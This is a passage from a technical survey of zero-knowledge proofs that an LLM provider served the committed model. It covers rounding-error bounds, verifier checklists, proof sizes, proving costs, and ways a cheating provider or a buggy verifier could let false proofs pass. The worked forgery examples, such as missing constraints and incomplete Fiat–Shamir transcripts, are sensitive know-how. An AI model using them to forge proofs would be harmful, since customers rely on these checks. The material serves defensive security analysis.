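The objection doesn't apply to a provider that serves the same integer model it proves, except when a value leaves its permitted range. A version of Sable for secret weights would have to handle that case, because whether it occurs depends on the weights.

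### Bounding the rounding error of each operation

FlashProve-Next leaves the served model in floating point. While the model runs, the server records the inputs and outputs of every matrix product and attention step. For each operation it checks, the prover computes a reference result from the recorded inputs. It also computes a limit on how far rounding could have moved the recorded output from that reference. The output passes if the difference is within the limit.

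In the opening example, the exact sum is 10.16. Rounding to three digits can put each of the four additions off by at most 0.05, so the limit is 0.2, and both 10.0 and 10.2 pass. The next operation's check starts from whichever value the server recorded, so the errors don't build up from one check to the next.

For a sum of products, the limit has the form

|recorded − exact| ≤ γ × (|*a*₁*b*₁| + |*a*₂*b*₂| + ...) + η

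where γ depends on the number format and on how many additions follow one another, and η covers numbers too small for the format. The limit uses the sizes of the terms because a fixed percentage of the result would reject honest work. With three digits, 10 + 0.04 − 10 comes out as 0 when the exact answer is 0.04, an error of 100%. The terms add up to about 20 in size, and an error of 0.04 is small by comparison.

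The provider commits to its limits for each kind of operation as part of the published model identifier. Song calls these limits a rounding contract. A public cap prevents the provider from choosing limits so loose that it could serve a cheaper model undetected.

Song could not check each layer as a whole, because worst-case errors multiply as they pass through several matrices. For Qwen3-0.6B, the median error limit for a whole layer was about 10⁸⁸ times the size of the layer's own contribution, so the check would have accepted anything. Recording every operation avoids this, but the server has to save about seven times as many numbers.

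Sampling needs a limit too. The prover recomputes the logits and accepts a token if some set of logits within the limits would have produced it, given the committed random key. The exact rule first chooses a group of 32 tokens and then a token within the group. This takes far fewer random values than one per vocabulary token, and a small error affects fewer choices than it would in a single list of all tokens. The rule excludes the usual method of speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them at random. A provider that uses this method would have to switch to a version in which the committed key decides every token.

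### How well the bounds hold

Song tested the limits on honest runs of five models with up to 30 billion parameters. The check rejected none of the 863,232 blocks from matrix products, the 983,040 blocks from experts, or the about 1.96 million rows from other operations, such as normalization.

These results are encouraging but can't show that honest failures are as rare as Song requires. If the blocks were independent, zero rejections in 1.85 million blocks would still be consistent with a true rate of about one in 600,000. A proof with the default settings checks more than 200 blocks, so up to about one honest response in 3,000 could fail, compared with Song's target of one in a million. Tests on ordinary text are also weak evidence about prompts that an attacker designs to cause large rounding errors.

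For those cases Song relies on a theorem that no honest response fails for numerical reasons, whatever the prompt, if every GPU operation stays within its committed limit. PyTorch, which most researchers use to run models, can break this condition because it allows partial sums in 16-bit precision by default. With that setting, 2,268 of 3,024 rows from two kinds of matrix product in Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the limit, by up to 31 times. Song also had to loosen the limit for an activation function after a real run violated it. Both errors would have made honest proofs fail, but neither would have let a false proof pass.

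Requiring 32-bit partial sums and logits fixed the PyTorch problem and slowed serving by 1.2% to 2.7%. Recording the values on Qwen3-4B reduced throughput by a further 1% to 13%, depending on batch size and text length.

The table gives the measured costs of the three approaches.

| What the provider does | System | Difference from the original model | Proving overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves the integer model | Sable | Most likely token differs at 13.7% of positions; perplexity 8.3% higher | 41 to 50 times |
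| Serves floating point, proves an integer copy | FlashProve | Most likely token differs at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text | 70 to 95 times |
| Serves floating point, proves it within bounds | FlashProve-Next | No change to the weights; sums, logits and sampling rule may need changing | About 103 times, for a proof that checks only a sample |

The overheads have different baselines. Solberg compares proving with Sable's own integer serving engine. Pogorelec's figure for FlashProve roughly matches Song's, which uses prefill on eight H100 GPUs as the baseline. Song's own overhead of 103 times is for Qwen3-0.6B answering one request at a time, which uses a GPU inefficiently. The overhead would be higher against a server that handles many requests at once. On present evidence, certified bounds preserve the served model's accuracy but don't reduce the overhead of proving.

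### The room that the tolerance leaves

Any limit that accepts an honest provider's rounding also accepts some dishonest shortcuts. In the example, a provider that left out all four small terms would record 10.0 and pass.

A provider can take this shortcut on a large scale in attention, because most earlier tokens in a long text get very little weight. Song measured how many of them a provider could ignore on Qwen3-4B if it knew the attention weights in advance. While staying within the limits, it could save 12% to 15% of all computation at 4,096 tokens and 52% to 55% at 32,768 tokens. Recording one more number per attention head and token reduces the saving at 32,768 tokens to 33% to 37%. A real provider would have to guess which tokens to ignore, so it would probably save less. Song excludes this kind of saving from the guarantee and asks providers to publish how much could be saved at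 each text length.

The check also misses some swaps between experts, because the provider may choose either one when their scores are exactly equal. When Song swapped one expert for another in single tokens, the check caught 11.5% of the swaps on Qwen3-30B-A3B and 38% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Many tokens had such ties.

In sampling, a provider that knows its own key can choose any token within the limits. For example, if a token has a 1% probability in a group that totals 5%, then by Song's formula, limits for 16-bit logits could let the provider output that token up to about 2.7% of the time. The rounding contract requires 32-bit logits because they reduce this figure to about 1.02%. Lower temperatures give the provider more freedom again.

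The limits are tight enough to detect lower-precision number formats. When Song simulated 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B, every matrix product with reduced precision exceeded its limit, typically by a factor of 55 or more. Song measured this on one small model and has not proved that neighbouring formats always differ enough to detect. The thresholds for spot-checking add further slack.

Song leaves several parts of the design open. Chunked linear attention, which some newer models use to process long texts faster, has no proven rounding limit. The check rejected none of 147,456 tokens from one such design, Gated DeltaNet, but the theorem does not cover these models. It is also unknown how often crashed or overloaded machines would make proofs fail or arrive late. Song has not measured the limits on logits for models with around 70 billion parameters, where the limits could be looser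 and give the provider more choice among tokens.

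## Checking a proof and trusting the verifier

To check a proof, a customer needs the proof file, a verifier program and some careful bookkeeping. Most bookkeeping mistakes cause no error message. The program accepts a valid proof of the wrong statement, and the result looks the same as a correct acceptance. A customer can avoid this by working in a fixed order:

1. Get the weight commitment from a public log or an evaluator's signed statement, and check that nobody has withdrawn it. If the customer takes it from the provider's reply instead, a proof for any cheaper model of the same shape passes. The verifier reports nothing unusual, so the swap comes to light only when someone compares the commitment with the log or with another customer's copy.
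2. Fix the architecture and the protocol version before opening the proof. Song puts a version number in the public statement. If the proof file could select the version, a provider could choose an old one with a known bug. Rechecking with the current verifier would expose this.
3. Rebuild the public inputs from the customer's own copy of the request and the reply. A program that reads the prompt from the proof file may accept a correct proof about another conversation. Only a comparison of the two texts would show the difference.
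4. Put the nonce stored for this request into the statement, then mark it as used. Without this step, a provider can send an old reply with its old proof. The customer would notice only by keeping earlier proofs and finding the same file twice.
5. Run the verifier on a machine the customer controls, and treat anything except an explicit acceptance as a failure. A provider's website can show a green tick for any file, and a careless script may count a crash as a success. Changing one byte of a valid proof is a quick test, because the program should then reject it.
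6. Record the result together with the statement, the commitment, the verifier version and the proof. A missing record does no harm until someone finds a bug in the verifier. The customer then can't tell which old replies need another check.

Rebuilding the inputs from text can go wrong, because the proof is about token numbers and a text can often be split into tokens in more than one way. A model may write "unable" as "un" followed by "able", even if the tokenizer normally uses a single token for the word. A customer who tokenizes the finished reply would then get different numbers, and a valid proof would fail the check. A safer method is for the customer to get the reply's token numbers from the provider, convert them back to text and compare this with the text received. The customer can tokenize the prompt directly, as long as both sides use the same tokenizer.

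The request also needs an unambiguous encoding. If a program joins the fields "ab" and "c", it gets the same bytes as for "a" and "bc", so one proof is valid for both requests. Song prevents this by recording the type and length of every field.

Sable's verifier does the quick checks first. It compares the commitment and the decoding policy with the expected ones, so a proof for the wrong weights fails within moments. It then replays the transcript, the sequence of messages and challenges in the proof, and checks that every number is smaller than the field's prime *p*. In a field with 101 elements, 5 and 106 represent the same element but have different bytes. Without this check, a provider could swap one for the other to change the hash, and therefore the challenges, without changing the values in the message.

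Solberg points out that rejecting a proof that fails only at the last check takes as long as accepting a valid one. A public service that checks proofs should therefore limit how many each user can submit.

### Proof size and checking time

A FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB. Pogorelec reports that checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one. Since extra threads help so little, an auditor with many proofs should give each thread its own proof. Twenty-four proofs might then take about half a minute, if the machine has enough memory, compared with almost seven minutes if all the threads worked on one proof at a time. Storage could be the bigger problem. The proofs for a million such requests would take up about 19 TB, so many customers will probably keep only a hash of each proof and rely on the provider to store the file.

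Sable's proofs are larger but cover longer texts. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the proof is 134.8 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one CPU core. Gailly and colleagues report checking times of 1 to 3.7 seconds for DeepProve, on much smaller models. Song's verifier checks an 8 MiB proof in 10.1 milliseconds, but that time is for only one of the six kinds of statement it handles.

The verifier of a Sable proof spot-checks the committed data at 153 random positions, and each position reveals four values from each of about 32,600 columns. At four bytes per value, this comes to 80 MB, more than half of the proof.

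The number of positions depends on how much security the designer wants. By Solberg's analysis, a false proof passes the check at each position with probability about 0.72, and at all 153 with probability about 2⁻⁷³. Before the prover learns the positions, it has to solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hash computations. A cheating provider has to repeat this work for every attempt, which Solberg counts as reducing the error to 2⁻¹⁰³. Without the puzzle, the verifier would need 216 positions for the same security, and their data would take 41% more space.

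Systems based on elliptic curves have much smaller proofs. zkLLM (2024) reported a proof of less than 200 kB for a model with 13 billion parameters, about a hundredth of the size of FlashProve's. Proofs in Groth16, a system common in cryptocurrencies, are much smaller still. Each consists of only three elements, as *FLIP-and-Prove R1CS* notes, and on the usual curves these take 128 to 192 bytes in total.

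Groth16 needs a trusted set-up, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then deletes the secrets. Anyone who keeps the secrets can forge proofs that are indistinguishable from real ones, so a customer could not let the provider do this alone. Projects usually ask many people to contribute randomness, which is safe as long as at least one of them deletes their share. The parameters also grow with the size of the computation. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens involves about 83 billion intermediate values, which is far too many for a practical Groth16 set-up.

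Hash-based systems need no secret parameters. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup*, by Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, describes an approach that assumes only that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Such systems should also remain secure against quantum computers, which could forge elliptic-curve proofs but, as far as anyone knows, would only moderately weaken a good hash function.

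A quantum computer built in 2040 makes no difference to a customer who checks a proof today. It could matter to a court that opens an elliptic-curve proof from an old archive, because someone might have used the computer to forge the proof and then backdated it. A public log that recorded the proof's hash in 2026 would show that the proof existed before the computer did.

| | Hash-based | Elliptic curves without trusted set-up | Groth16 |
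|---|---|---|---|
| Example | FlashProve, Sable | zkLLM | Used mainly for smaller computations |
| Proof size | Tens to hundreds of megabytes | Under 200 kB | 128 to 192 bytes |
| Checking time | 17 to 56 seconds | Seconds | Milliseconds |
| Trusted set-up | No | No | Yes |
| Expected to resist quantum computers | Yes | No | No |

A provider can also combine two proof systems by using the second to prove that the first system's verifier accepted a large proof. The customer then downloads only the small outer proof. But if the outer proof uses elliptic curves, the customer loses the protection against quantum computers.

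Solberg plans to use hash-based outer layers and has built the part that proves hash computations. Checking a 4,096-token proof takes 4.2 million hash computations. Solberg measured 2.8 microseconds to prove each one, so the hashing alone would add about 12 seconds of proving, not counting the time to commit to the hashing data.

### How a sound protocol fails as software

A proof system can have a correct security theorem and still accept forged proofs, because the theorem is about the protocol on paper. Programmers have to implement every rule of the protocol in code, and forgetting one may have no visible effect.

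In the rounding check from zkGPT, the provider supplies 3 as the rounded value of 17/5, and the proof has to show that 25 ≤ 34 and 34 < 35. If a programmer left out the second comparison, the provider could claim that 17/5 rounds to 0, because the first comparison would become −5 ≤ 34, which is true. Tests with honest proofs would never reveal the error, because every honest proof would still pass.

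This is called a missing constraint. In 2019, the developers of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, discovered that a hash function in their proof system lacked one. Anyone who knew about the bug could have withdrawn other people's money with a false proof. The developers used it to move the money to safety.

Some missing constraints are harder to see. In a lookup argument, each false entry adds a fraction such as 1/(λ − 9) to one side of an equation. In a field with 101 elements, 101 copies of the same false entry add 101/(λ − 9), which is zero because 101 equals zero in that field. A provider could therefore make the same mistake 101 times and pass. Real fields are larger, but Sable's prime is only about 2.1 billion, and a proof for 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups. Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, about half the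 prime, and checks each group separately.

One way to test for missing constraints is to write forged proofs that the verifier should reject. Solberg's tests corrupt each message of a proof in turn, and try proofs with different weights or with tokens that do not follow from the seed. Other forgeries target particular constraints. In one, a false normalization satisfies the equation modulo *p* but not in ordinary whole numbers. The verifier rejects this proof, but accepts it once Solberg removes a single limit on the size of the input. This shows that the limit is necessary, but the tests can't rule out a forgery that nobody thought of.

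A second common fault is a wrong transcript, in which the hash that produces the challenges leaves out part of the statement. In the earlier sumcheck example, the customer's row was (1, 2), the weight column was (6, 8), and the correct product was 22. Suppose the hash leaves out the row, so the provider can choose it last. The provider claims that the product is 23, sends the polynomial 6 + 9*X* + 2*X*², and gets the challenge 3. At 3, the polynomial equals 51 and the weight column's extension equals 12.

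The provider now needs a row whose extension at 3, multiplied by 12, gives 51. In the field with 101 elements, the row (1, 61) works because its extension at 3 is 80, and 80 × 12 = 960, which is 51 modulo 101. The verifier then accepts the claim that this row times the column is 23, although the correct product is 90. A customer would notice the strange row if they supplied the whole input, but might not if they let the provider add a hidden system prompt.

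In 2022, the security company Trail of Bits found transcript errors in several independent proof libraries and named the problem Frozen Heart. One error came from the original paper on Bulletproofs, a widely used proof system. The paper described the hash incorrectly, so programmers who followed it wrote insecure code.

### Fiat–Shamir with a real hash function

A more theoretical problem remains even with a complete transcript. Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transformation, including Solberg's, usually treat the hash as an ideal random function, but every real hash is a fixed program. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that are secure with an ideal hash and insecure with any real one, but they had designed those protocols to fail.

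In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found the same weakness in a standard protocol based on GKR. For any hash function, they could construct a computation for which a cheating prover can get a false result accepted. They could also rewrite an ordinary computation so that it gives the same outputs but allows this forgery.

Their main attack works only if the proved computation can evaluate the hash used for the challenges. The proposed fixes try to make this impossible, for example by using a hash that takes more consecutive steps than the proved computation has, or by restricting which computations the system accepts. Other proposals change the transformation.

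If the customer fixes a public transformer architecture in advance, the provider can't use the most direct method of attack, which is to substitute a computation built for it. But the provider still chooses the private weights, and it is unclear whether specially chosen weights could have the same effect. An error bound such as Sable's 2⁻¹⁰³ therefore depends on the hash behaving like an ideal one in this setting.

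### What FlashProve's formal proofs cover

FlashProve's builders wrote much of their security argument in Lean to guard against mistakes. In Lean, a theorem and its proof are code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero knowledge.

They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, and Pogorelec describes it as a reference for a faster C++ verifier, which customers would normally use. The two gave the same result on every test proof.

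That agreement is good evidence that the C++ verifier handles ordinary proofs correctly, but an attacker would look for an unusual file that only the C++ verifier accepts. An evaluator or court that needs more certainty about a particular proof can also run the Lean verifier on it.

The C++ program also has to read almost 19 MB of data from a party the customer distrusts, and a memory error in the program could let a malicious file take over the customer's machine. Song tries to reduce this risk in FlashProve-Next by writing the verifier in Rust, with a setting that rejects any code that bypasses the language's memory checks.

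The FlashProve team warns that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code may not match. Succinct, a company that develops zero-knowledge software, describes one such mismatch in its own work in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. When the company used Lean to check a paper with 30 pages of dense mathematics, it found that one protocol had a weaker form of zero knowledge than the paper claimed.

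Nobody has to read all of FlashProve's Lean code to benefit from it. According to 杨, it makes up 95.2% of the repository, at almost 400 MB, and Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work on the project. Lean's kernel rejects an invalid proof whether a person or a model wrote it, but it doesn't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means.

Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files that all build successfully. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks use misleading definitions or types and pass every automatic check, including one by a separate kernel. Only a person who reads the definitions can catch them.

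For a proof of inference, a reader has to confirm that the theorem establishes knowledge soundness, not just that suitable weights exist. They also need to compare the Lean definition of the model with the real architecture, and find out which inputs the verifier takes as given, what the theorem assumes about the hash, and how large an error it allows.

FlashProve's repository includes an interactive visualizer to help with this. Succinct made a similar document that shows each Lean theorem next to its English version, and found it made the review much easier. Song instead labels every technical claim in FlashProve-Next as resting on a Lean proof, a proof on paper, an assumption or a measurement.

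The kernel can have bugs too. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two August 2026 reports of errors in Lean's official kernel and describes AI agents as very effective at finding such problems. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which Claude wrote and proved consistent, and a single command rechecks a project with all of them. Disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026, slides). The same reasoning supports having two verifiers for FlashProve.

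The largest remaining gap is between the theorems and the C++ verifier, which the team has tested but not proved correct. Recent work suggests that closing this gap is feasible. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's protocol library, down to its unmodified machine code. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that specify what the code should do and how the processor works.

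FlashProve's prover isn't formally verified either. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, so it would mainly harm the provider. For example, if the prover reused random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs could leak information about the weights. The verifier would still accept them, because it checks whether the statement is true and can't detect leaks.

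## How long proving takes and why

On one H100 GPU, FlashProve takes about a minute to prove a single 1,024-token request to Llama 4 Maverick. When it works on 24 requests at once, the same GPU proves about 110 tokens per second, which averages out to nine seconds per 1,024 tokens, but all 24 requests finish together.

A customer waiting for a proof cares about the proving time. The provider needs to know the number of tokens proven per second to work out how many GPUs will keep up with its traffic. It also needs to know the proving overhead to work out how much the proofs add to its bill. This overhead is the GPU time for the proof divided by the GPU time for ordinary inference on the same tokens. The amount of memory the prover needs determines which machines can run it. A change that improves one of these figures can make another worse.

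### Batching

Razzaq reports FlashProve's throughput for three batch sizes, with 1,024 tokens per request. Dividing the number of tokens in a batch by the throughput gives that batch's proving time.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second | Time until the proofs are ready | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.41 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.23 | 221 s | 9.2 s |
| 64 | 123.31 | 531 s | 8.3 s |

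Increasing the batch from one request to 24 makes throughput about six times higher and the wait almost four times longer. Going from 24 to 64 adds only 11% to throughput and makes the wait 2.4 times longer. FlashProve's performance guide describes the largest batch as unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory.

In the first two rows, proving takes about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request. This formula gives 500 seconds for 64 requests, close to the 531 in the table. So when FlashProve proves a request alone, almost 90% of the time probably goes to work that requests in a batch could share. One such task is checking the weight commitment, according to *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (孙, 2026), a detailed account of the technical report. All the requests in a batch use the same query data for this check. The formula also implies a maximum of about 145 tokens per second,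 however large the batch.

Customers also have to wait for the batch to fill. If one request arrives every 10 seconds, the 24th arrives 230 seconds after the first, so the first customer waits 451 seconds for a proof and the last waits 221.

FlashProve's figure of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens, and each proof in the main test checked only one output token. 孙 reports that when the builders checked every output token, proving took no measurably longer and throughput was about 39 output tokens per second. The lower figure is the relevant one for a provider that charges by output token.

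### What the overhead is compared with

FlashProve reports that proving a request takes about 72 times as much GPU time as the baseline, an 8-bit floating-point version of Maverick running in vLLM on eight H100s. According to 孙, the baseline includes only prefill, not decoding. Proving a batch of 24 requests takes 221 seconds on one GPU, so prefill for the same requests must have taken about 3 GPU-seconds, or less than half a second on all eight GPUs. At the heaviest load, the server processes more tokens per GPU-second while the prover's speed stays the same, so the ratio rises to 94. For a request proven alone, the ratio to the same baseline would be about 460.

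Prefill is a fair comparison for the computation, because the proof also covers all the tokens in a single pass. But a provider's bill also includes decoding, which usually takes more GPU time per token. In long replies, decoding one token at a time can limit the throughput of the whole service, as vLLM (2026) explains in a post on speculative decoding.

The two throughput figures, 39 and 110, suggest that about 364 of the 1,024 tokens in a request were in the reply. If decoding takes five times as much GPU time per token as prefill, ordinary inference would take 2.4 times as much GPU time as prefill alone, and the overhead would fall from 72 times to about 30.

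The ratio also depends on how the provider runs its server. insideHPC's *AI Inference* (2025) reports that Nvidia ran Maverick on eight of its newer Blackwell GPUs at more than 1,000 tokens per second for each user in one setting, and at 72,000 tokens per second for all users together, or 9,000 per GPU, in another. If a single user had the whole server at the first setting, each GPU would produce about 125 tokens per second, hardly more than FlashProve proves on an H100. These speeds come from different chips, so dividing them doesn't give a real overhead, but the example shows how much smaller a prover's overhead can look when the baseline is inefficient.

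GPU time also doesn't count the other hardware that proving requires. Pogorelec notes that FlashProve needs 24 CPU cores and about 290 GB of ordinary memory alongside its GPU. If proving takes 72 times as much GPU time as prefill, a provider that proved every request would need 72 such machines for each GPU it keeps busy with prefill.

### Published proving times

In early 2023, researchers were still measuring proofs of simple networks. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared the time and memory that six proof systems needed for multi-layer perceptrons, which are stacks of weight matrices without attention. In 2024, zkLLM proved a pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A year later, zkGPT proved GPT-2 in under 25 seconds on a CPU. Qu and colleagues report that this is 185 times faster than the 2024 system ZKML, which implies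 that ZKML would have needed more than an hour.

Two groups have since timed DeepProve independently. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured 57.1 tokens per minute for a model with 0.27 billion parameters, 11% below the rate DeepProve's developers had reported. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used DeepProve to test how numerical precision affects proving time.

The only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin. The open-source system VerInf produced it on a DGX Spark, a small desktop machine from Nvidia. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* also includes early figures published by the start-up Attestable, which has not disclosed its proof system.

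| Date | System | Model | Hardware | Tokens | Proving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | One A100 | About 2,000 | Under 15 min | Measured |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | 16-core CPU | Not stated | 21.8 s | Measured |
| Before Nov 2026 | VerInf | Maverick, 400 billion | One DGX Spark | 1,000 | 14.3 h | Measured |
| Aug 2026 | Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 | About 16,000 | About 5 min | Calculated from the company's 53 tokens/s |
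| Sept 2026 | DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | CPU, 32 threads | 16 | 104 s | Measured |
| Oct 2026 | NanoZK | GPT-2, 124 million | GPU | One pass | About 14 min; 2 min on 12 GPUs | Projected |
| Oct 2026 | zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | GPU | 512 | 131 s | Sum of separately timed operations |
| Nov 2026 | DeepProve | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | CPU, 24 threads | 512 | About 9 min | Calculated from the measured 57.1 tokens/min |
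| Nov 2026 | Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One GPU | 4,096 | 64 to 100 s | Calculated from measured rates |
| Nov 2026 | FlashProve | Maverick, 400 billion | One H100 | 1,024 | 59 s alone; 221 s in a batch of 24 | Calculated from measured throughput |

The rows don't form a ranking, because the proofs have different properties and ran on different hardware. Sable's proof does not hide the weights, while FlashProve's and zkLLM's do. zkLLMPoT certifies a score on a set of texts. The two proofs of Maverick use different software, but they also ran on different hardware. Per token, FlashProve was almost 900 times faster than VerInf on a single request, but an H100 also reads its memory about twelve times faster than a DGX Spark.

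Solberg compares several systems by their proving time per parameter per token. zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), Sable 0.48 to 0.75, and FlashProve 0.56. Attestable's figure works out at about 0.6. Part of the progress since zkLLM comes from hardware. Solberg's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the one zkLLM used.

FlashProve's figure of 0.56 picoseconds also depends on two choices. It is based on only the 17 billion parameters that Maverick uses for each token, and counting all 400 billion would lower it to 0.024 picoseconds. The figure is for a batch of 24, and it rises to 3.4 picoseconds for a single request.

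Developers also start their timers at different points. DeepProve doesn't count the run of the integer model that produces the witness, so *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* adds that time back before comparing DeepProve with other provers. In NanoZK, Wang measured 184 seconds to prove one attention block with rows of 256 numbers. Preparing the proof system for that block took another 1,018 seconds, though a provider can reuse the preparation for every block of the same shape.

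Text length can distort a comparison even when the software and the model are the same. Proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 in 104 seconds is a rate of about 9 tokens per minute, but Gailly and colleagues report 174 tokens per minute. The shortness of the text explains part of the gap. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, proving 32 tokens took only about 1.8 times as long as proving 4, so most of the time at 4 tokens went to work that doesn't depend on length. But if that trend continued for longer texts, the rate would level off at about 27 tokens per minute, so the rest of the gap must come from differences in hardware or settings.

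### Field arithmetic and nonlinear steps

GPUs run language models quickly because they have special circuits for multiplying matrices of low-precision numbers. An H100 can do roughly 1,000 trillion 8-bit multiply-and-add steps per second. A prover's field arithmetic normally runs instead on the general integer units, which do around 15 trillion operations per second, and a single multiplication modulo a 31-bit prime takes several operations.

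The random challenges make the numbers even larger. A 31-bit prime allows too few possible challenges to guard against repeated attempts at cheating, so systems that use such a prime draw the challenges from a larger field, whose elements typically consist of four 31-bit numbers. After the first round of a sumcheck, the prover has mixed a challenge into every value, so each is four times as long. Multiplying two such values in the most direct way takes 16 small multiplications.

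Rounding the weights more coarsely does little to reduce this work. On a GPU, 4-bit weights use a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones, but a prover typically turns each weight into a full field element at either precision. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* compared 16-bit weights with 12-bit ones and found that precision affected proving time much less than text length did.

Slow multiplication is still not the main problem, because sumcheck avoids most of the multiplications in a matrix product. Liang and colleagues break down the proving time of zkLLMPoT for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text:

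| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Products with weight matrices | 4.1 to 6.0 s |
| Normalization | 2.6 to 3.1 s |
| Activation function | 3.0 to 5.0 s |
| Products of queries and keys | 4.6 to 10.3 s |
| Softmax | 56% to 64% of the total |
| Total | 41 to 59 s |

One of the four models is OPT-1.3B, an older open model from Meta. At 512 tokens, its weight matrices require about 670 billion multiplications, and its attention heads produce about 200 million scores. The multiplications make up nearly all of the arithmetic in ordinary inference, but the softmax checks on the scores take over half of the proving time.

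Yang and colleagues also say that proofs take extra computing time and memory because of nonlinear operations and the need to imitate real numbers in a finite field. They report that OpenLLM outperforms earlier systems that prove a whole model and is about as efficient as the best interactive protocols.

Softmax accounts for a smaller share of the proving work in large models, which have fewer attention heads for their size. In Liang and colleagues' estimates, a model with 104 times as many parameters takes only 8.3 times as long to prove. Solberg likewise describes attention as a small part of FlashProve's work at 1,024 tokens.

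### Commitments, weight openings and data movement

A server normally discards an intermediate value as soon as the next operation has used it. For Qwen2.5-32B, it keeps only the keys and values that later tokens need, about 131,000 numbers per token. Sable's proof for the same model involves about 20 million values per token. The prover must keep each value it has committed to until it has finished proving facts about that value, or else compute it again.

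Commitments take time as well as memory, because a hash-based prover must encode the values with an error-correcting code and hash the result. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes committing to every intermediate step as a major bottleneck of older methods. GKR avoids most of these commitments. A prover like zkGPT's commits mainly to rounded values, so a model with fewer roundings needs fewer commitments.

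Sable's 83 billion values for 4,096 tokens take up 332 GB at four bytes each, about four times the memory of an H100. A prover that can't hold everything at once has to work through the model in pieces. Systems that use memory less efficiently can run out with much smaller models. In NanoZK, the combined proof for one layer of a model with rows of only 256 numbers needed more than the 64 GB in Wang's machine.

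During a sumcheck, memory speed often limits the prover more than arithmetic speed does, even when the data is already on the GPU. In each round, the prover reads a long list of values, does a few multiplications with each and writes back a list half as long. By contrast, a GPU multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices uses every entry 4,096 times, so it does much more arithmetic for each number it reads.

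FlashProve keeps the 232 GB of weights in the host computer's memory and copies them to the GPU in segments. An H100 can receive at most about 64 GB per second from the host, so copying all the weights once takes at least 3.6 seconds. Copying is a small part of the roughly 52 seconds that a batch shares, unless the prover goes through the weights many times.

Opening the weight commitment probably accounts for more of the proving time. According to 孙, the provider stores only about 2.15 GB from FlashProve's 39-minute offline phase. The encoded weights would take far more space, so the prover presumably has to recompute some of the encoding for each batch. Sharing this work among 24 requests would help explain why batching improves throughput so much.

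Weight commitments are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models. Solberg found that Sable's proofs of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token, take 6 to 11 times as long per active parameter as FlashProve's proofs of Maverick. Part of the reason is that Sable's work on the weight commitment covers all 30.5 billion weights, not just the ones a token uses. The work of proving attention also doesn't decrease when fewer experts are active.

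### Limited parallelism

A GPU is fast only when it has thousands of operations to run at once. A sumcheck over about a billion terms has 30 rounds, and each round halves the number of terms. In the last 14 rounds, fewer terms remain than an H100 has arithmetic units, but the prover still has to run these rounds one after another. FlashProve fills some of the GPU's idle time by working on several requests concurrently.

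Extra CPU threads don't help existing provers much either. zkComposer addresses this by splitting one proof into several, each covering a group of consecutive layers. The provider has already run the model and knows every layer's inputs, so it can prove all the groups at the same time. Neighbouring proofs share a commitment to the values that pass between them. On GPT-2, this makes proving up to 4.83 times faster than with zkGPT. Splitting the text as well as the layers raises the speedup to 6.84 times.

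NanoZK also proves layers separately. In Wang's CPU tests, using one worker for each layer and two for the ends of the model made proving only 2.66 times faster, because the workers competed for the same fast memory on the chip. Wang expects separate GPUs to avoid that problem. With 12 GPUs, the projected time for GPT-2 falls from 14 minutes to 2.

For DeepProve, Gailly and colleagues measured a throughput of up to 1,855 tokens per minute after dividing the work among several machines.

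ZK-DeepSeek, by another researcher named Wang, divides the work much more finely. It cuts every large matrix into short segments, proves each segment separately and merges the proofs in pairs until one remains. Each step handles only a small piece of the model, so the method can in principle cover DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The size of the final proof doesn't depend on the size of the model. But with segments of 256 numbers, a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 65,536 small proofs and almost as many merges. The provider can reuse the proofs about the weights for later requests, subject to the precautions about the random number *z*, but each request needs new proofs for the intermediate values.

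### The 1,024-token limit

FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, or about 750 English words, including the prompt and the reply. Maverick can read up to a million tokens, according to Vultr's *Llama 4 Maverick 17B 128E*, a page of instructions for running the model.

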